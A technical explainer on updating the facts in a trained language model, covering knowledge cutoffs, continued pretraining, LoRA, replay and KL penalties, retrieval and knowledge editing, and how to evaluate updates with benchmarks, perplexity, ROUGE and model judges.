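# Updating the Facts in a Large Language Model: Continued Pretraining, Rephrasing and Memory-Based Methods

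## What updating a trained model's facts involves

Knowledge updating means changing a trained language model so that its answers reflect events later than its training data. A large language model learns nearly all its facts about the world in one long training run, so its knowledge ends with the most recent text in that run. If a retailer later closes its shops in a country, the model will still recommend them. Developers could train a new model from scratch on more recent text, but this is too expensive to do routinely. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, was originally trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. It is cheaper to train the existing model a little further on documents that report what has changed.

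### How a model holds facts

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The AI company Anthropic's current tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, turns roughly 555,000 words into a million tokens, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. To produce an answer, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers (usually billions of them) that the network applies to its input. The "8B" in Llama-3.1-8B stands for 8 billion parameters.

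Training sets the weights. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token of an enormous body of text, and a loss function scores the predictions. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the next-token loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really does come next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the right token costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and certainty costs nothing. An algorithm, gradient descent, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average. (Perplexity, a common score for language models, is the exponential of this loss.)

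A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that ends by naming who wrote "A Room of One's Own". A model can predict the last words well only if its weights somehow encode that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. The training formula gives every token equal weight, so the token that carries the news in an article counts exactly as much as the comma after it. This matters a good deal when the purpose of training is to teach the news.

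Researchers have trained models on artificial data to estimate how much their weights can store. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts it at 2 bits per parameter for facts in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). Using random data, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). At the lower figure, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Larger collections of facts can exceed a model's capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in the database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. A few thousand news items would need far less space, though a heavily trained model may have little to spare. A harder problem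 is that the weights contain no entry for a given company that an engineer could correct. Predictions about that company use many of the same weights as predictions about everything else.

### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has seen no training text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page gives April 30, 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four of its current Claude models. Researchers often use much older models for updating experiments. Öncel and colleagues take December 2023 as the cutoff for the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models and for OLMo 2, whose training data is public.

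A model's stated cutoff date is approximate. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a web crawl that ran until about May 2026 and other data from as late as August 6, more than three months after the stated cutoff. Anthropic distinguishes the end of the training data from the reliable knowledge cutoff, the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Cheng and colleagues found in *Dated Data* (2024) that a model's effective cutoff for a particular source, such as Wikipedia, can differ drastically from the reported one, because web crawls contain old copies of pages and deduplication filters miss many of them. They give the example of a person who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 but whose tax information ends in 2022.

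Asking a model for its training cutoff is not a reliable way to find it. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports a cutoff of July 2024 from the developer, September 2023 from tests on dated facts, and September 2021 from the model's own answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the release date is the only strict upper bound. Anyone planning an update therefore has to test which facts the model already has, since a document's date is only a rough guide to whether its content is new to the model.

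### Kinds of factual change

The simplest facts to add are about an entity that did not exist at the cutoff, such as a newly founded company, because the model has no earlier answer to compete with the right one. In most other cases, the model already has an earlier answer. The old fact is what the model's answers reflected before the update, and the new fact is what replaces it in the update documents.

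Some updates change a single detail of a fact. When a person moves from Boston to New York, replacing the city's name corrects the old sentence. Most research benchmarks have consisted of such swaps. Li and Goyal (2025) argue in *Memorization vs. Reasoning* that these swaps misrepresent the news, where a change tends to have causes and consequences. In one of their invented updates, the Edinburgh International Science Festival stops taking private sponsorship. Swapping one word in the old statement can't express this change, which also affects other facts: a list of events that the investment firm Baillie Gifford sponsors should no longer include the festival. Li and Goyal built a collection of 1,000 updates, each for a different real entity, and classed 89.8% as broader rewrites like this one and 10.2% as swaps. A language model produced the updates when asked for realistic changes, so these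 shares don't measure how often each type occurs in real news.

*Bring Your Own Knowledge*, a survey by Wang, Stoll and colleagues (2025), describes a scheme for retaining time-invariant knowledge, removing outdated knowledge and acquiring new knowledge. Li and Goyal instead want the model to keep both the old fact and the new one, and to give the new one when a question concerns the present, whether or not the question mentions the change. Their position is the better default because people also ask about the past, and a model that had lost all trace of H&M's Russian shops could not explain what it meant for H&M to leave Russia. Removal makes sense where the old "fact" was always wrong, or where someone has a right to have it deleted.

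Keeping both the old and new facts leaves the model with two competing answers, and the old one starts with a large advantage. Li and Goyal note that next-token training favors what is frequent in the text over what is recent. The old fact may have appeared in thousands of pretraining documents, while each new fact appears in five articles in their collection.

### Training methods and safeguards

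Continued pretraining (CPT) further trains a trained model with the next-token loss on new documents, as if these came at the end of the original training text. It needs only the documents, whereas supervised fine-tuning on question-answer pairs needs a person or another model to write the pairs from the documents first. The fine-tuning loss counts only the answer $y$, given the question $x$. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, write it as the average of $-\log P(y \mid x)$ over all pairs. Many papers also use "fine-tuning" for training on raw documents.

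LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of parameters to train, and it works with either kind of data. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million.

Replay and the KL penalty both serve to protect what the model could already do. Replay mixes older training text, or something like it, into the update; Li and Goyal add 1% from RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. The KL penalty works on the loss instead. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, add it to the next-token loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ as follows:

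$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(M_{\text{ref}} \parallel M_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the model in training and $M_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference, either the original model or the version from the previous pass over the data. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily departures from the reference count.

### Retrieval and knowledge editing

Two other approaches, retrieval and knowledge editing, avoid training on documents. Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a question arrives, a search system finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Retrieval is easy to keep current and works even for models whose weights are secret. For many users it is the only option; OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra lists web search among the supported tools and marks fine-tuning as unsupported. Retrieval works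 poorly when the question doesn't point to the relevant document, such as a request for clothes shops in Moscow that never mentions H&M. Knowledge editing changes the weights, one fact at a time. The editor states the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris), and supplies a replacement object. ROME, a well-known method, identifies the middle layers of the network that matter most for the prediction and solves a least-squares problem to find a change to a weight matrix that yields the new object. Its successor, MEMIT, edits thousands of facts at once.

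Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, object that much of the editing literature assumes ready-made "factoids", whereas real updates come as documents of several sentences or paragraphs. A program could extract triples from news articles, but they would leave out much of the information. When H&M leaves Russia, for example, no new object replaces Russia in the triple, and there is no slot for when the company left, why, or what happened to the shops. Editing also aims to overwrite the old fact, which is wrong when that fact should survive as history.

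### What an update should achieve

An update has three aims. The model should learn the new fact, so that it correctly answers direct questions that name the entity and ask about the change. It should also use the fact to answer indirect questions, which don't name the entity but have answers that depend on what happened to it. Finally, the update should preserve the model's other facts and its skills, such as arithmetic and following instructions. A model can meet the first aim without meeting the second. In Li and Goyal's example, a model may correctly state that H&M has left Russia but still suggest H&M when asked where to buy clothes in Moscow.

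Learning new facts conflicts with preserving what the model already knows because both depend on the same weights. A training step that makes an article about H&M more probable also shifts predictions about other companies and about topics unrelated to retail. Engineers can limit how much the weights change with a small step size, a low-rank correction or a large $\lambda$, but this also slows learning. Mousavi and colleagues found that with a strong penalty for departing from the original model, the updated model kept its general skills but learned almost no new facts.

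An update to a model should also change its answers about related facts, but not about facts that remain true. If a festival breaks with its sponsors, for example, answers about the sponsors should change too. Wang and colleagues list two standard criteria for judging edits that reflect these competing aims. Portability measures whether an edit carries over to related facts and chains of reasoning, and locality measures whether unrelated answers stay the same. The next-token loss doesn't help determine which answers should change, since it rewards only predicting the words of the training articles. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on deliberately false replacements, such as Lyon for Paris as the capital of France, and found that correct answers turned wrong for facts up to five links away in a graph of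 connected facts.

A model can also learn a new fact without using it in other contexts. It can lower its loss on an article by getting better at continuing that article, but nothing in the training procedure makes it use the new fact in a conversation about shopping.

Updating is also difficult because most people use post-trained models, which developers have already taught to follow instructions and reason. Repeating post-training after every update is too expensive to be practical, so Padmanabhan and colleagues require a method to work directly on the post-trained model. They found that plain training on documents does the most damage to the skills that post-training added.

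The severity of the conflict depends on the circumstances, and published results disagree. Mousavi and colleagues trained instruction-following models repeatedly on revised Wikipedia pages and found that unrelated skills declined from the first pass under every strategy except the one that blocked learning. Öncel and colleagues trained on fresh crawls of the web and found that average scores on general tasks barely changed, although many individual answers flipped from right to wrong. They attribute the good result on older facts to the crawls, because some 60 to 70% of the web addresses had appeared in earlier crawls and the new data therefore already contained a lot of replay. A narrow set of articles about recent changes lacks this built-in replay.

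## Writing the test before training: questions, perplexity and ROUGE

A model that correctly answers a question about recent events after an update may have already known the answer, guessed it, or worked it out from the wording of the question, so the developer should write the test before training starts and run it on the original model for comparison. Mousavi and colleagues, for example, used current Wikipedia pages to write ten questions about each of 100 people and places, but did not limit the questions to facts that had changed. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 60% on questions about the better-known half before any further training, and its best updated version scored only 3 points more.

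### Building the Knowledge Update Playground

Li and Goyal avoid this problem in the Knowledge Update Playground, a collection of invented updates with articles to train on and questions to ask afterwards. They built it for two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write most of it.

Li and Goyal first used GPT-4o to propose candidate entities in ten categories, such as people, companies, landmarks and laws. Each test model then wrote a Wikipedia-style article about each candidate, and Li and Goyal kept the candidates whose articles shared enough two-word sequences with the real Wikipedia page. This left 1,000 entities that the models could already describe to some extent.

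GPT-4o next listed five current facts about each entity. Each fact had to be objective and open to change, which excludes "Geoffrey Hinton invented Boltzmann machines" (it can't change) and "NVIDIA is a visionary AI company" (an opinion). For each fact, GPT-4o invented a new one that contradicted it and a chain of events leading to the change. GPT-4o was instructed not to simply swap a name or a number, which is why broader rewrites make up nine tenths of the collection.

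Li and Goyal then tested the models on both facts with True/False questions. They kept a pair only if the models answered True to the old fact and False to the new one, and about 30% of the pairs failed. The check is a little weak, because a model answering at random would pass a quarter of the time. They also kept only one update per entity, since updates to the same entity often contradicted each other.

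Finally, GPT-4o wrote five news articles about each update, for different groups of readers and with dates from 2025 to 2027, and revised them to match the style of real articles. Li and Goyal mixed these 5,000 articles, which contain 3.3 million tokens, with real news about the same entities, about 48 articles per entity. The training text totals 55.7 million tokens, and only 6% of it comes from the articles that the test covers. The model never trains on the one-sentence statements of the old and new facts, which Li and Goyal reserve for the test. Many earlier benchmarks use the bare new fact as the training text, and Li and Goyal doubt that results from such an artificial setting carry over to real documents.

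### Why the updates are fictitious

Real news can test whether a model learns new facts only if it is more recent than the model's training data. TemporalWiki, an established benchmark, consists of facts that changed or stayed the same between snapshots of Wikipedia. *When to Review* (2026), a paper on continued pretraining, points out that the public snapshots are now older than the cutoff of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so they can only test whether that model keeps what it knows. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) wanted to use real news in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, so they had to choose an old model. They trained Llama-2, whose knowledge ends in September 2022, on 117 articles from 2023 and 2024 and tested it with 468 questions.

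Invented updates stay new to models with later training cutoffs because the events never happened. But a later model may have read the invented articles, since the Playground is public, and an old fact may stop being true in reality. Anyone who uses the collection with a newer model should repeat the True/False check and drop the pairs that fail.

Fictional updates are also less realistic. Li and Goyal told GPT-4o to avoid mundane explanations such as retirement, closure or relocation unless it had no other option. In one update, the United Nations climate conferences turn into ceremonial events with no meaningful negotiations. Such a claim may be harder for a model to learn than news that a company has a new chief executive, so low scores on the Playground may partly reflect how strange the updates are.

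### The questions

The Playground has 6,260 questions. In the first thousand, the model is given four statements about an entity and must pick the new fact over three distractors, false statements written to mislead. GPT-4o wrote the distractors from the entity's Wikipedia page, with instructions to make them longer and more detailed than the right answer. In the example it received, the right answer is that the fashion model Gigi Hadid now manages her own career without an agency, and one distractor is that her clothing line is trying to enter the Chinese market.

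Random guessing would score 25% on these questions. Before the update, Llama scored 14.2% and Mistral 16.1%. They did worse than chance because Li and Goyal had selected new facts that the models rejected, while the distractors build on real details of the entity and so look more likely. The right baseline is therefore the model's own score before the update. Even then, a rise from 14% to 25% doesn't show that a model has learned the new facts, since it could also reach 25% by losing the old information and guessing. The baseline also depends on the prompt. Adding a recall step, in which the model writes down what it remembers before answering, raised the untrained scores to 21.9% for Llama and 26.4% for Mistral.

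The instruction about length creates another loophole. If GPT-4o followed it, the right answer is always the shortest option, so a model could score well by picking the shortest. The untrained models evidently did not do this, even after seeing four worked examples, but varying the lengths would be safer.

Another thousand questions include the old fact among the four options, so wrong answers show whether the model still chooses the old fact or makes some other error. Before the update, Llama chose the old fact 93.0% of the time and the new one 1.0%. The wording, "Which of the following about" the entity "is True?", gives no date, which is a weakness in a test of models that should remember both facts. Adding "as of 2027" would make it clear which fact is the right answer.

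The prompt supplies the new fact, and about 4,200 free-form questions test details beyond it. For the Volvo XC40 Recharge, an electric car, the old fact is that Volvo updates its software over the air, and the new fact is that Volvo has switched the car to its own operating system. One question is when Volvo began using that system, and another is why Volvo prefers updates by USB drive. The date can only come from the articles, but a model could guess a plausible reason, such as security, without reading them. The untrained model should therefore be tested on these questions too. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, grades the answers against the articles.

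Unlike the earlier questions, the last 60 are indirect, like the H&M question about where to buy clothes in Moscow. Li and Goyal wrote them by hand because GPT-4o could not do so reliably. Each question calls for a list that is likely to include the entity. They chose entities for which both models had answered the multiple-choice questions correctly, so a failure would suggest that the model had trouble using the fact, not that it had never learned it. They then sorted the answers by whether they agree with the old fact, the new fact or neither. With only 60 questions, small differences between training methods mean little.

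Mousavi and colleagues include two useful types of question that the Playground lacks. Some specify a period, which removes the doubt about dates. Others reword another question. A model that answers only one version correctly has probably guessed, or has learned a phrase from the article rather than the fact.

### Perplexity

Perplexity needs no questions at all, only text. It is the exponential of the next-token loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the same as the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

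$$\text{PPL} = \exp(\mathcal{L}) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)^{-1/T}$$

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

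The number of tokens $T$ depends on the tokenizer, so perplexities from models with different tokenizers are not comparable. If another tokenizer cut the same text into six tokens and the model gave the whole text the same probability, 1/64, its perplexity would be 2, half as high, even though it predicted the text equally well. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy adjust for this by raising model B's perplexity to the power $n_B/n_A$, the ratio of B's token count to A's, which puts it on model A's scale. They measured the effect on WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia text, which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into 288,768 tokens and the tokenizer of Mistral's Mixtral model splits into 328,704. On Llama 3's scale, the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B rises from 4.10 to 4.99.

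Perplexity also depends on how the text is divided. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so software has to split a long document into pieces, and the first tokens of each piece have little context before them. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports a perplexity of 19.44 for GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, when the pieces don't overlap and 16.44 when they overlap by half. On the Playground's invented articles, Li and Goyal measured 7.89 for Llama and 5.86 for Mistral before training, but that gap doesn't establish that Mistral predicted the articles better. Perplexities are safe to compare only between two versions of the same model, on the same text and with the same settings.

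Even this comparison is a weak measure of whether the model has learned a particular fact. Suppose a single token in a 500-token article carries the news, and training raises that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5. The average loss falls by only 3.9/500, or about 0.008, and a perplexity of 5.00 becomes 4.96. Learning the newspaper's style slightly better could easily have a larger effect. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) makes the same objection, that frequent tokens and local grammar dominate the average, and proposes a test that uses pairs of continuations differing only in a fact, one true and one false. The test counts how often the model gives the true one the higher probability, and takes about as much compute as measuring perplexity. How far perplexity misleads in practice matters for deciding when to stop training.

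### ROUGE

Scoring free-form answers requires a rule for comparing them with a reference answer. ROUGE is a family of such rules. Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced them for a different job, which was to compare summaries written by computers with summaries written by people. For sequences of $n$ words, the recall version is

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences in the reference that the answer also contains}}{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences in the reference}}$$

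ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference.

For example, the reference "The company closed all Moscow shops" has six words and five pairs of neighboring words. The false answer "The company kept all Moscow shops" contains every word of the reference except "closed", so it scores 5/6 on ROUGE-1. It shares three pairs ("the company", "all Moscow" and "Moscow shops"), so it scores 3/5 on ROUGE-2. The true answer "It no longer sells clothes in Russia's capital" shares no words with the reference, so all its ROUGE scores are 0.

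| Answer | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company closed all Moscow shops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The company kept all Moscow shops (false) | 5/6 | 3/5 | 5/6 | 0 |
| It no longer sells clothes in Russia's capital (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting longer sequences does not solve the problem. Lin (2004) illustrated this in workshop slides with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get equal scores on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, although they differ on who died. ROUGE-L scores them 3/4 and 2/4 because it takes word order into account, but it can't separate "closed" from "kept", where the order is the same.

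Recall also ignores extra words in the answer. The answer "The company closed, or perhaps kept, all Moscow shops" would get full marks on ROUGE-1 recall. Many researchers therefore use the F1 version, which combines recall with precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference.

ROUGE is less misleading when reference answers are short. Mousavi and colleagues score with ROUGE-1 recall, ask for reference answers of at most five words, and stop the model after 25 tokens. If the reference is a person's name, ROUGE-1 recall roughly measures whether the answer contains that name. Partial credit is still a problem, since an answer with the right surname and the wrong first name earns half a point.

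### Exact match and grading by a language model

Exact match gives a point only if the answer is identical to the reference, so it rejects the true answer about the Moscow shops as well as the false one. It works for little besides multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a letter.

A language model used as a judge can compare meanings. It receives the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". A competent judge would reject "kept" and would probably accept the sentence about Russia's capital, though a strict one could reject it because a company without shops may still sell online. The grading instructions have to cover such cases. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark for list answers, describes the same two kinds of disagreement between its judge and ROUGE. The judge accepts "title game" for "championship game" and marks down answers that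 share most of their words with the reference but give the wrong year.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared both methods with human graders. Three people labeled each of 200 answers from a Mistral model to questions from Google searches. Agreement with their labels, where 1 is perfect, was 0.723 for GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.3. The sample exaggerates the gap because the researchers chose many answers on which the two methods disagreed, but in those cases the judge was usually right. GPT-4o-mini also grades answers to the Playground's free-form questions.

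Language-model judges also make mistakes. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing amounts of factual error to answers and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. The scores from language-model judges generally tracked the added errors less closely than those from other techniques, including methods that split an answer into sentences and check each one. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of how to teach a model facts without harming its general behavior, reduces the risk by using three judges from different model families. Each judge compares the answer with a card that lists the core facts, and the answer passes only if at least two judges find all of them supported. For an update test, a panel like this is the best of these options, with a person checking a sample of the verdicts. ROUGE remains useful as a free, repeatable first check.

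### Acquisition, retention and forgetting

After marking every answer right or wrong, the developer can compare results on the same questions before and after the update. An answer that goes from wrong to right counts as acquisition, one that stays right counts as retention, and one that goes from right to wrong counts as forgetting. Öncel and colleagues note that the change in accuracy equals the acquisition rate minus the forgetting rate, when both are shares of all the questions.

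The difference alone is not enough. For example, a model's score on 100 questions about older facts might rise from 60 to 64.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 42 (retention) | 18 (forgetting) |
| Wrong before | 22 (acquisition) | 18 |

The model gained 4 points overall but lost 18 answers, or 30% of those it got right before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that gains don't cancel out such losses, since knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Real updates show the same pattern. In Öncel and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.9 points on True/False questions about events after its cutoff, as 16.0% of answers changed from wrong to right and 14.2% from right to wrong.

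Some of these changes are only guesses that came out differently. Two models that both guess at random on True/False questions will show 25% forgetting, although neither knew anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting due to chance from the accuracies before and after, $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, and the number of options $k$:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}})$$

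If the questions in the invented example had four options, this would be $(0.40/3) \times 0.36$, or about 5 of the 18 lost answers. With True/False questions it would be about 14 of the 18, which is a good reason to prefer more options or free-form answers. The formula assumes the model makes a fresh guess each time. A lightly updated model will often repeat its earlier guess, so the correction probably removes too much.

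Other researchers use "acquisition" and "forgetting" for different quantities, so percentages with the same label may not be comparable across papers. Mousavi and colleagues measure both by entity, comparing each pass over the data with the previous one. An entity counts as acquired when its average score over ten questions reaches 60%, and as forgotten when that score falls below 60%. They treat a 60% average as six right answers out of ten, but ten answers that each contain three of five reference words would also average 60%. In *InstructReplay*, acquisition is the net gain in confirmed answers, and forgetting is the average drop across five tests of general ability.

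### Control tests

The last part of the test checks knowledge that the update should not change. Li and Goyal check the old facts by telling the updated model that the date is December 2023 and repeating the True/False question about each one. Their models answered True at least 97% of the time. A model that answered True to everything would also pass, so the test should also ask about the new facts with the 2023 date, where the correct answer is False. For facts unrelated to the update, Öncel and colleagues use questions about news from before the cutoff from Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates questions from each day's articles.

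Researchers test general skills with public benchmarks, most commonly MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Öncel and colleagues run thirteen benchmarks, including all seven that Abonizio and colleagues use.

| What the test covers | Tests | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Old facts that the update replaced | True/False questions with an earlier date | Li and Goyal |
| Other facts from before the cutoff | Daily Oracle | Öncel and colleagues |
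| Exam and science knowledge | MMLU | Li and Goyal; Mousavi and colleagues; Öncel and colleagues; *InstructReplay* |
| | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA | Öncel and colleagues; Abonizio and colleagues |
| | SciQ | Öncel and colleagues |
| Everyday and social reasoning | PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | Öncel and colleagues; Abonizio and colleagues |
| | SocialIQA | Öncel and colleagues; Mousavi and colleagues |
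| | COPA, CommonsenseQA | Öncel and colleagues |
| Yes/no reading questions | BoolQ | Öncel and colleagues; Abonizio and colleagues |
| Arithmetic | Basic Arithmetic | Öncel and colleagues |
| Mathematics, hard reasoning, code, following instructions | MATH-500, BBH, HumanEval+, IFEval | *InstructReplay* |

Most of these are multiple-choice tests, which a model can pass even if it can no longer write a usable answer. For a post-trained model, the tests in the bottom row matter most because they require it to solve a problem in full, write working code or follow a format. *InstructReplay* counts only declines when combining scores, so that a gain in mathematics can't offset a loss in coding, and reports the largest single decline alongside the average. Every training method also needs its own control run. Li and Goyal ran MMLU only on the models with plain continued pretraining and assumed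 that rephrasing and memory-conditioned training would give similar results.

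## Continuing pretraining on the new documents

Once the developer has written the test and recorded the original model's scores, training can begin. For continued pretraining, the developer has to choose a starting model, the documents, a learning rate, how many weights to train, and how many passes to make over the data.

### The procedure

Continued pretraining starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. A base model has had only pretraining, so more of the same training suits it, but the developer must then post-train it to make it a usable assistant. Companies with their own post-training data can do this. Others usually have to update a model that has already been post-trained, and risk losing some of its skills. They can reduce this risk by keeping the model's usual format and mixing in ordinary text. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-following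 model from Google, on 87 million tokens of questions and answers about changing facts, in Gemma's own chat format. It added 53 million tokens of web text to protect the model's general ability.

Web pages need cleaning first. The developer separates the main text from the menus and advertisements and removes junk and duplicates. The developer then cuts the remaining text into sequences of a fixed length, often 2,048 tokens. The software processes many sequences at once, as a batch, and updates the weights once per batch, which is called a training step.

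The learning rate sets the size of the steps. It usually rises from zero to a peak (the warm-up) and then decays. Öncel and colleagues warm up over 500 steps and then lower the rate linearly to a tenth of the peak. The warm-up helps because the optimizer, the algorithm that computes the steps, relies on running averages of recent gradients, which are unreliable at the start. The decay lets the weights settle. The peak should normally be far below the pretraining peak. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on a web crawl from May 2013 and then updated them with 113 later monthly crawls. A peak of $10^{-4}$ worked best, 30 times lower than in their pretraining. Higher peaks gave worse predictions of both old and new text, while lower peaks preserved predictions of old text better but gave worse predictions of new text.

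Full training can change every weight, but the optimizer has to store extra numbers for each one. LoRA avoids most of that memory use by training only a low-rank correction to the weights, which the developer can remove to undo an update. At rank 128, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about a million parameters, 6% of the full matrix. A correction of very low rank may be too small for a large update.

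One training pass is enough for a large corpus in which many pages cover the same events, but a small collection needs several passes. Results can vary widely from one pass to the next when the collection is small.

### Six models and recent web text

Öncel and colleagues ran this procedure on six base models: two from the OLMo 2 family, three Llamas and Google's Gemma-3-1B. Their text came from FineWeb-Edu. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built that dataset by selecting web pages that a classifier rated as highly educational, as described in *The FineWeb Datasets*. The pages used here come from crawls between March 2024 and June 2025, or from August 2024 onward for Gemma, whose cutoff is later. The main corpus has 6 billion tokens, and a larger one with a lower quality threshold has 40 billion. One machine with eight H200 GPUs was enough for every run.

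The test questions come from Daily Oracle, a benchmark that Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) designed in *Are LLMs Prescient?* to measure forecasting, so the questions are worded as predictions. One question is where the second known US case of bird flu in a human will be reported by March 2024 (the answer is Texas). For models with a December 2023 cutoff, there are 4,875 True/False and 4,863 four-option questions about later events.

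The main score is Macro-F1. For each possible answer, such as "Yes", precision $P$ is the share of the model's "Yes" answers that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the true "Yes" cases that it finds. Their harmonic mean is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, and Macro-F1 is the average $F_1$ over all possible answers. A model that always answers "Yes" to balanced yes/no questions gets 50% accuracy but a Macro-F1 of only 0.33.

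| Model | Original training tokens per parameter | Macro-F1 change, events after cutoff | Macro-F1 change, events before cutoff | True/False answers after cutoff: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 | 25.3% / 13.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 | 16.0% / 14.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 | 20.6% / 15.6% |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 21.5% / 16.7% |
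| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 | 18.1% / 13.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 10.7% / 11.8% |

Scores rose by an average of 0.043 for events after the cutoff and 0.027 for earlier ones. When Öncel and colleagues repeated the training of two models, the later-event scores changed by up to 0.015, so the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B are close to noise. They also updated three Qwen3 models without tuning the learning rate, and all three improved by 0.03 to 0.05 on later events. However, they had to assume a cutoff date for these models because the developer doesn't publish one.

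On the thirteen tests of general skills, each model's average accuracy stayed within 0.01 of the original. Scores on individual tests changed more. OLMo2-1B gained 10 points on the reading test BoolQ and lost 7 on CommonsenseQA.

### How much of the gain is new knowledge

Guessing could produce many of the gained and lost answers. OLMo2-7B answered 54% of the later True/False questions correctly before the update and 63% afterwards. Harmon and colleagues' formula for chance forgetting gives $0.46 \times 0.37$, or 17%, which is more than the 13.1% of answers the model lost. Many of the 25.3% it gained may be lucky guesses too. The published figures also conflict, because the gained and lost answers imply a rise of 12.2 points, while the accuracies imply a rise of 9.

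Across all their runs, Öncel and colleagues found that models that gained more correct answers also lost more, about 0.6 for each additional answer gained. They attribute this to facts sharing the same weights, but random changes in guesses would also make gains and losses rise together.

Some of the Macro-F1 gain comes from a more even balance of True and False answers. On later True/False questions, Gemma's Macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy rose by only about 4 points.

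An additional test gives more reason to doubt that the gains come from learned facts. Öncel and colleagues wrote questions about events later than any of the training text, so the models could not have read about them. Five of the six models improved here too, and the average gain was 0.028, about two thirds of the gain on the main test. The researchers conclude that the models had not simply memorized pages, and they attribute the improvement to more current knowledge and reasoning. This is plausible, since a model that knows who holds an office will make better guesses about next month's news. But then most of the gain on the main test may not require any memory of the events in the questions.

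The four-option questions are the best sign that the models learned something specific to the new period. All six models improved on questions about later events, by 4.1 points on average, compared with 0.5 points for earlier events. A general improvement at answering multiple-choice questions should have helped with both.

### Whether re-crawled pages act as replay

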